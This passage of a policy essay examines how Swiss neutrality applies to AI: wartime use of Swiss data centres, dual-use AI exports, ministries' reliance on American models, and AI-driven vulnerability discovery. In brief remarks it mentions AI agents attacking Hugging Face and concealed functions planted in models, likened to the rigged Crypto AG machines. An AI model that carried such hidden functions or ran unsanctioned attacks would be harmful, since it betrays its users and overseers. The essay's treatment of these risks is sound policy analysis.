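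It is less clear which uses of a data centre the rules forbid. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace*, a CSS report (Cordey and Kohler 2021), starts from the technologies that the law explicitly mentions. A neutral state may let warring states use its telegraph and telephone lines. If it restricts their access, it must treat both sides alike and make the companies that own the lines do the same. But it may not let warring states set up military communication equipment on its territory or move weapons across it. Scholars disagree about whether a cyber attack passing through a neutral state's cables is more like a telegram or a weapon.

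AI computing fits neither comparison well. A telegraph office passes on a message that someone else wrote, whereas an AI model produces something new, such as a list of targets. If the American army ran its payroll software near Zurich, this would be close to ordinary commerce, but using agents there to break into Chinese air-defence networks would mean launching the kind of operation that the Swiss position paper rules out. A model that ranks targets in drone images lies between the two, because no attack is launched from Swiss soil but the data centre contributes to one. There is a good case for treating such a model like the banned communication equipment, since it directly serves the war from a fixed place in Switzerland. No court or government is known to have tested this argument.

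Enforcement would be difficult. The FDFA points out that a state can close its airspace to certain aircraft but cannot filter internet traffic in the same way. Rented computing power is easier to control than passing traffic, because the operator has a contract with the customer and bills it. But an army could rent through a front company, and the operator might not see what the chips were calculating. The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Wahrung der schweizerischen Neutralität (Neutralitätsinitiative)»* (2024), a message to parliament, limits the duty to protect Swiss territory to what is reasonable. It would be reasonable to expect more of Switzerland if operators had to identify all large customers in peacetime, whatever their nationality.

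Most hostile acts in cyberspace also fall short of a war between states. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had used Swiss servers, Switzerland would have had a security problem but no duties under the law of neutrality. Even in a war, the other side might reject the Swiss interpretation. When Cordey and Kohler wrote their report, China and Russia disputed whether humanitarian law applied in cyberspace at all, and only six states had published a view on neutrality in cyberspace. Martin Dahinden, a former Swiss ambassador, likewise warns in *Swiss Neutrality in the Age of Cyber Warfare* against simply deducing a neutral state's duties from the existing law.

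### A Swiss company selling dual-use AI

The law of neutrality mainly binds states, so a private company may trade with countries at war. Swiss companies did so extensively during the Second World War, above all with Nazi Germany. But the Swiss government may not supply war goods from its own stocks, and if it restricts private exports of them, it must treat both sides equally. It could therefore let a Zurich company sell targeting software to both the United States and China during a war between them, or to neither.

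Swiss export law has long been stricter than this, but on 29 November 2026, 54.3% of voters approved an amendment to the War Materiel Act that relaxed it, according to The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules*. Companies can now export to 36 partner countries, including the United States, even during an international conflict, as long as the deliveries give no military advantage. The exports must also be compatible with neutrality, and the government can block individual deals, according to Fakti's *Switzerland approves freer arms exports*. Buyers no longer always have to promise not to pass the weapons on.

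In a major war, the reform may change less than its supporters hope. The Swiss authorities say that neutrality and the rule of equal treatment still prohibit deliveries to Ukraine. By the same reasoning, if the United States went to war with China, Switzerland would have to stop supplying the United States or offer China the same goods. The partner list will be most useful in conflicts that the law of neutrality does not cover, such as when a partner country helps another government fight rebels.

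AI companies may also gain less than makers of ammunition. Swissinfo reported before the vote that stricter controls on dual-use technology, introduced in 2025, cover AI, quantum computing and advanced chip manufacturing. Such controls could affect many companies because, as Leo Eigner of the CSS observes, almost all research is dual-use. Marc Pollefeys, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich who also directs a Microsoft laboratory, warns that legal hurdles could cut companies off from American, EU or NATO contracts and drive some abroad.

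There is little evidence for such an exodus. The drone maker Destinus moved its headquarters to the Netherlands in late 2024, and its founder said that a Swiss holding company could not have benefited from possible NATO and EU orders. But Destinus also wanted to be near its customers and suppliers. Auterion, an ETH Zurich spin-off whose autopilot software is used by hundreds of drone manufacturers, moved to Munich and Arlington, near Washington, but has not said whether export rules played a part. The American AI laboratories expanding in Zurich do research and have little reason to worry about arms exports.

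A sale can be lawful and still damage Switzerland's credibility. For decades Crypto AG, a company in Zug, sold cipher machines that American and West German intelligence had secretly rigged. *Operation RUBICON*, a legal analysis of the affair, considers it unlikely that the company supplied or serviced such machines in Yugoslavia or Iraq around the wars of 1999 and 2003. Doing so would have put Switzerland in breach of the law of neutrality. Still, Switzerland's complicity fits its image as a neutral that belongs to the West. A Chinese buyer of Swiss AI software would have reason to fear similar tampering, because a hidden function in a model can be at least as hard to find as a weakness in a cipher machine.

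### A ministry that runs on an American model

Neutrality law does not forbid a Swiss ministry from drafting its letters with an American model. Eugenio Benincasa, a cybersecurity researcher at the CSS, told Swissinfo that technological dependence does not in itself compromise neutrality but "limits the country's room for manoeuvre". Swissinfo reported that in June 2026 the US government blocked all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable model, and the company had to take it off the market without notice. A ministry that relied on that model would have lost access overnight, even though Switzerland had no dispute with the US government or Anthropic.

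The damage from such a loss depends on how quickly the ministry can replace the model. In a hypothetical example, the chance of a cut-off is 5% a year, and each month without a working system costs CHF 2 million. If finding a replacement takes six months, the expected loss is CHF 600,000 a year (0.05 × 6 × 2 million). If a tested substitute is ready within two weeks, the expected loss falls to about CHF 50,000. The ministry could therefore spend up to CHF 550,000 a year on keeping a substitute ready. The substitute only needs to be good enough for urgent work, even if it is worse than the best American model.

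Dependence on foreign AI could conflict with Switzerland's legal duties as a neutral state. According to the Swiss Federal Council, a permanently neutral state may not create conditions in peacetime that would make it impossible to meet its duties in war, a rule that includes the ban on joining military alliances. For example, the Swiss air force might feed its radar data into an American AI system that automatically shares the results with US forces. If the United States then went to war with another state, Switzerland would be supporting one side until someone cut the connection. If the air force could not work without the system, the government would have to choose between neutrality and air defence.

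Cordey and Kohler discuss a similar problem with sharing information on cyber threats, and suggest clauses that would suspend the sharing when it endangers neutrality. A contract for military AI could include such a clause, but the air force would also need to practise working without the AI.

### Palantir, Huawei and the limits of independence

Several Swiss public institutions, including the armed forces, have decided against using software from Palantir, the American company behind the Maven targeting software, partly because of concerns about sovereignty and national security. Benincasa contrasts these decisions with the case of Huawei, whose cheap telecommunications equipment can be particularly hard to replace. He says Switzerland judges each technology and supplier separately, according to what the United States and China can offer.

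He advises Switzerland to reduce its dependence first in the most sensitive areas: critical infrastructure, public administration, defence, intelligence and healthcare. Where no Swiss product exists, it should at least buy a European one. He calls complete independence a "utopia". His advice is sensible, but rejecting Palantir helps only if the replacement is easier to control. Another American program running on an American cloud would leave the armed forces almost as exposed as before.

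A model that runs on the ministry's own servers offers more protection, because nobody abroad can switch it off. China produces strong models of this kind, but the ministry would find it hard to rule out hidden functions in them. Officials in Washington have also considered banning foreign open-source models in the United States. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released their own open model, Apertus, in September 2025. They trained it on chips from the American company Nvidia, so even a Swiss model depends on foreign hardware. This dependence is less urgent, because chips already installed at the supercomputing centre in Lugano would keep working if the United States banned further exports.

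The American laboratories in Zurich do little to reduce Swiss dependence. Google's largest engineering centre outside the United States is there, and Switzerland benefits from its researchers' taxes and knowledge. But Google's headquarters decides who may use the models they develop, and it must obey the US government.

### Equal distance from Washington and Beijing

Jean-Marc Rickli of the GCSP is more concerned with credibility and outside pressure than with technical replacements. He told Swissinfo that staying equally distant from Washington and Beijing is "increasingly difficult", because countries have to choose a side to avoid possible sanctions. Both powers use access to their technology as leverage. For instance, a Swiss firm might have to stop using Chinese components to keep its American customers, and then face retaliation from Beijing.

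The law of neutrality has never required a country to keep an equal distance from rival powers in peacetime, and Switzerland did not do so during the Cold War. According to the Swiss Federal Council, the country was then firmly in the Western camp ideologically and economically, and in 1951 it informally joined the embargo against the communist bloc. Washington was already influencing where Swiss companies could sell advanced technology at that time.

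Rickli is still right that the choice has become harder. The Soviet Union sold Switzerland little technology that the Swiss could not buy elsewhere, while China is now both an important customer and a supplier of equipment that is expensive to replace. Cordey and Kohler had noticed the trend by 2021, when the United States and China were pressing smaller states to take sides in their public statements and technology purchases. Switzerland can respond without treating every American and Chinese product the same way. If it published its security criteria for excluding suppliers and applied them to both Palantir and Huawei, the American and Chinese governments could at least check that they were not being singled out.

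### Chinese hackers and automated searches for weaknesses

Benincasa's research on how China finds vulnerabilities, software flaws that let an attacker in, shows why the choice of supplier is only part of the problem. In *From World Champions to State Assets*, published by War on the Rocks, he writes that China relies on a relatively small pool of elite civilian hackers to find critical weaknesses in American systems. For the security conference LABScon, he identified 120 Chinese companies that offer attack-and-defence exercises or cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training.

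AI could make such a small pool of experts far more productive. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group claims to have found 1,000 vulnerabilities with AI. Anthropic had made similar claims about its model Claude Mythos. Benincasa considers the Chinese system closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work, than to Mythos, which runs the whole process autonomously, according to the security vendor Cato Networks (2026). Cato Networks adds that independent experts have confirmed less of 360's work than of Anthropic's.

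The difference matters because the number of experts still limits the output of a system that automates only some stages. Suppose an expert needs ten days per vulnerability, six to find it and four to confirm that an attacker could use it. A tool that finds vulnerabilities instantly raises the expert's output two and a half times, but China still needs the expert. A system that also confirms them can run in a thousand copies, so its output depends mainly on computing power.

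If either side finds software flaws faster, Switzerland has less time to repair the software its ministries use, whether American, Chinese or European. Swiss defenders would want the same tools so they could search their own networks first. Anthropic initially kept Mythos from the public to prevent abuse. This was a reasonable precaution, but it also let an American company decide which defenders could use Mythos.

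### The power of technology companies

SEPOS, the government's security policy office, goes further than Benincasa. It believes that American and Chinese companies are "jeopardising strategic stability" through their growing influence over how states wage war and over states' economic and military capabilities. As an official assessment, this carries more political weight than the two researchers' opinions, but Swissinfo reports it without the reasoning.

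To undermine strategic stability in the narrow sense, a company would have to give a nuclear-armed state a reason to strike first or build up arms quickly. This is conceivable if a state tracks enemy missiles with a private company's satellites and AI, because an outage might make it fear a surprise attack. But the United States and China can compel their own companies to cooperate, and both have good reason not to let one supplier control their nuclear warning systems.

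SEPOS's concern is more convincing for conventional war and for smaller states. A country that plans artillery strikes with a foreign company's software may have to fight differently if the company changes its terms. In the case of Anthropic's model in June, though, the government had power over the company. Switzerland should therefore worry about both companies and their governments, because a friendly supplier may be unable to keep its promises when its own government intervenes.

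SEPOS also notes that it is partly unclear how international law applies to new technologies, and that some governments prevent norms from becoming established. If a company's servers became part of a war, Switzerland might have to rely on rules that the warring states did not accept.

### The neutrality vote of September 2026

The neutrality initiative would have made Swiss practice stricter. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «Wahrung der schweizerischen Neutralität (Neutralitätsinitiative)»* (2026) contains the proposed article for the constitution, which had four paragraphs:

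- Switzerland is neutral, and its neutrality is permanent and armed.
- It joins no military alliance and cooperates with one only if it comes under direct military attack or another state prepares such an attack.
- It takes no part in wars between other states and imposes no sanctions on the warring parties, except to meet UN obligations or to stop others from evading sanctions through Switzerland.
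- It uses its neutrality to prevent and resolve conflicts and is available as a mediator.

On 27 September, 70.15% of voters rejected the initiative, according to FDFA's *Neutrality* (2026). It failed in all 26 cantons on a turnout of 47.06%, according to Fakti's *Swiss Foreign Minister Ruled Out Rejecting Neutrality After Referendum*. The government can still decide on sanctions case by case and cooperate with NATO. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said the result was "not a vote against neutrality". The right-wing Swiss People's Party, which had supported the initiative, accepted defeat, but one of its lawmakers said it would have to act again if the government adopted tougher sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation* (2026).

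The initiative would have changed little about the data centre or the ministry's American model. The duty to keep warring states out of Swiss data centres comes from international law, and the text did not cover buying foreign software. But the initiative could have affected sanctions on technology. Switzerland could not have joined an EU ban on selling advanced chips to a state at war, although it could have stopped traders from using Switzerland to get round the ban.

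The initiative would have harmed cyber defence more. Switzerland takes part in research and training at NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, and the initiative might have forced it to leave. The exception for an attack in preparation would have helped little, because defenders cannot make up for years of missed joint training once intruders are in the network.

Swiss voters mostly approve of how their government practises neutrality, but a mediator also needs the trust of the parties to the conflict, which a Swiss vote cannot secure. Supporters of the initiative for stricter neutrality argued that the sanctions against Russia had breached neutrality. Moscow agreed and urged the Swiss to vote yes, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. In August 2022 Russia rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow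 because it no longer considered Switzerland neutral.

### Whether neutrality helps Switzerland host AI talks

Maxime Stauffer of the Simon Institute in Geneva believes that Switzerland's neutrality still helps create space for dialogue on AI. He suggests channels to prevent unintended escalation and talks on limiting the use of AI against critical infrastructure. The Swiss foreign ministry has not confirmed any official Swiss mediation between the United States and China on AI. Such mediation could still be taking place, since mediators often work in secret, but without confirmation the public case for Switzerland's role rests on its record as a host.

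Switzerland has a good record as a host, with American and Chinese officials holding talks in Geneva on AI in 2024 and on tariffs in 2025. But a host provides rooms, security and discretion, while a mediator carries proposals between the parties and helps them find a compromise. Neutrality is not essential for hosting either, since none of the countries that held the earlier AI summits was permanently neutral. The tariff talks also did not earn Switzerland much goodwill from Washington, which imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods three months later.

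Switzerland has carried messages between the United States and Iran for decades because the two governments have no diplomatic relations. The United States and China need an intermediary much less, at least while they are talking to each other, because they have embassies in each other's capitals and agreed on a channel for AI incidents by themselves in September 2026.

A Swiss role becomes more plausible if that channel breaks down. After a cyber attack by AI agents, for example, neither government might want to call first, and a Swiss diplomat could pass on technical evidence that the attack was unintended. Both sides would have to trust that the evidence stayed confidential, so the diplomats should not translate or summarise it with an American or Chinese company's online model. An open model on the foreign ministry's own servers would be good enough for this, even if it lagged behind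 the best American ones.
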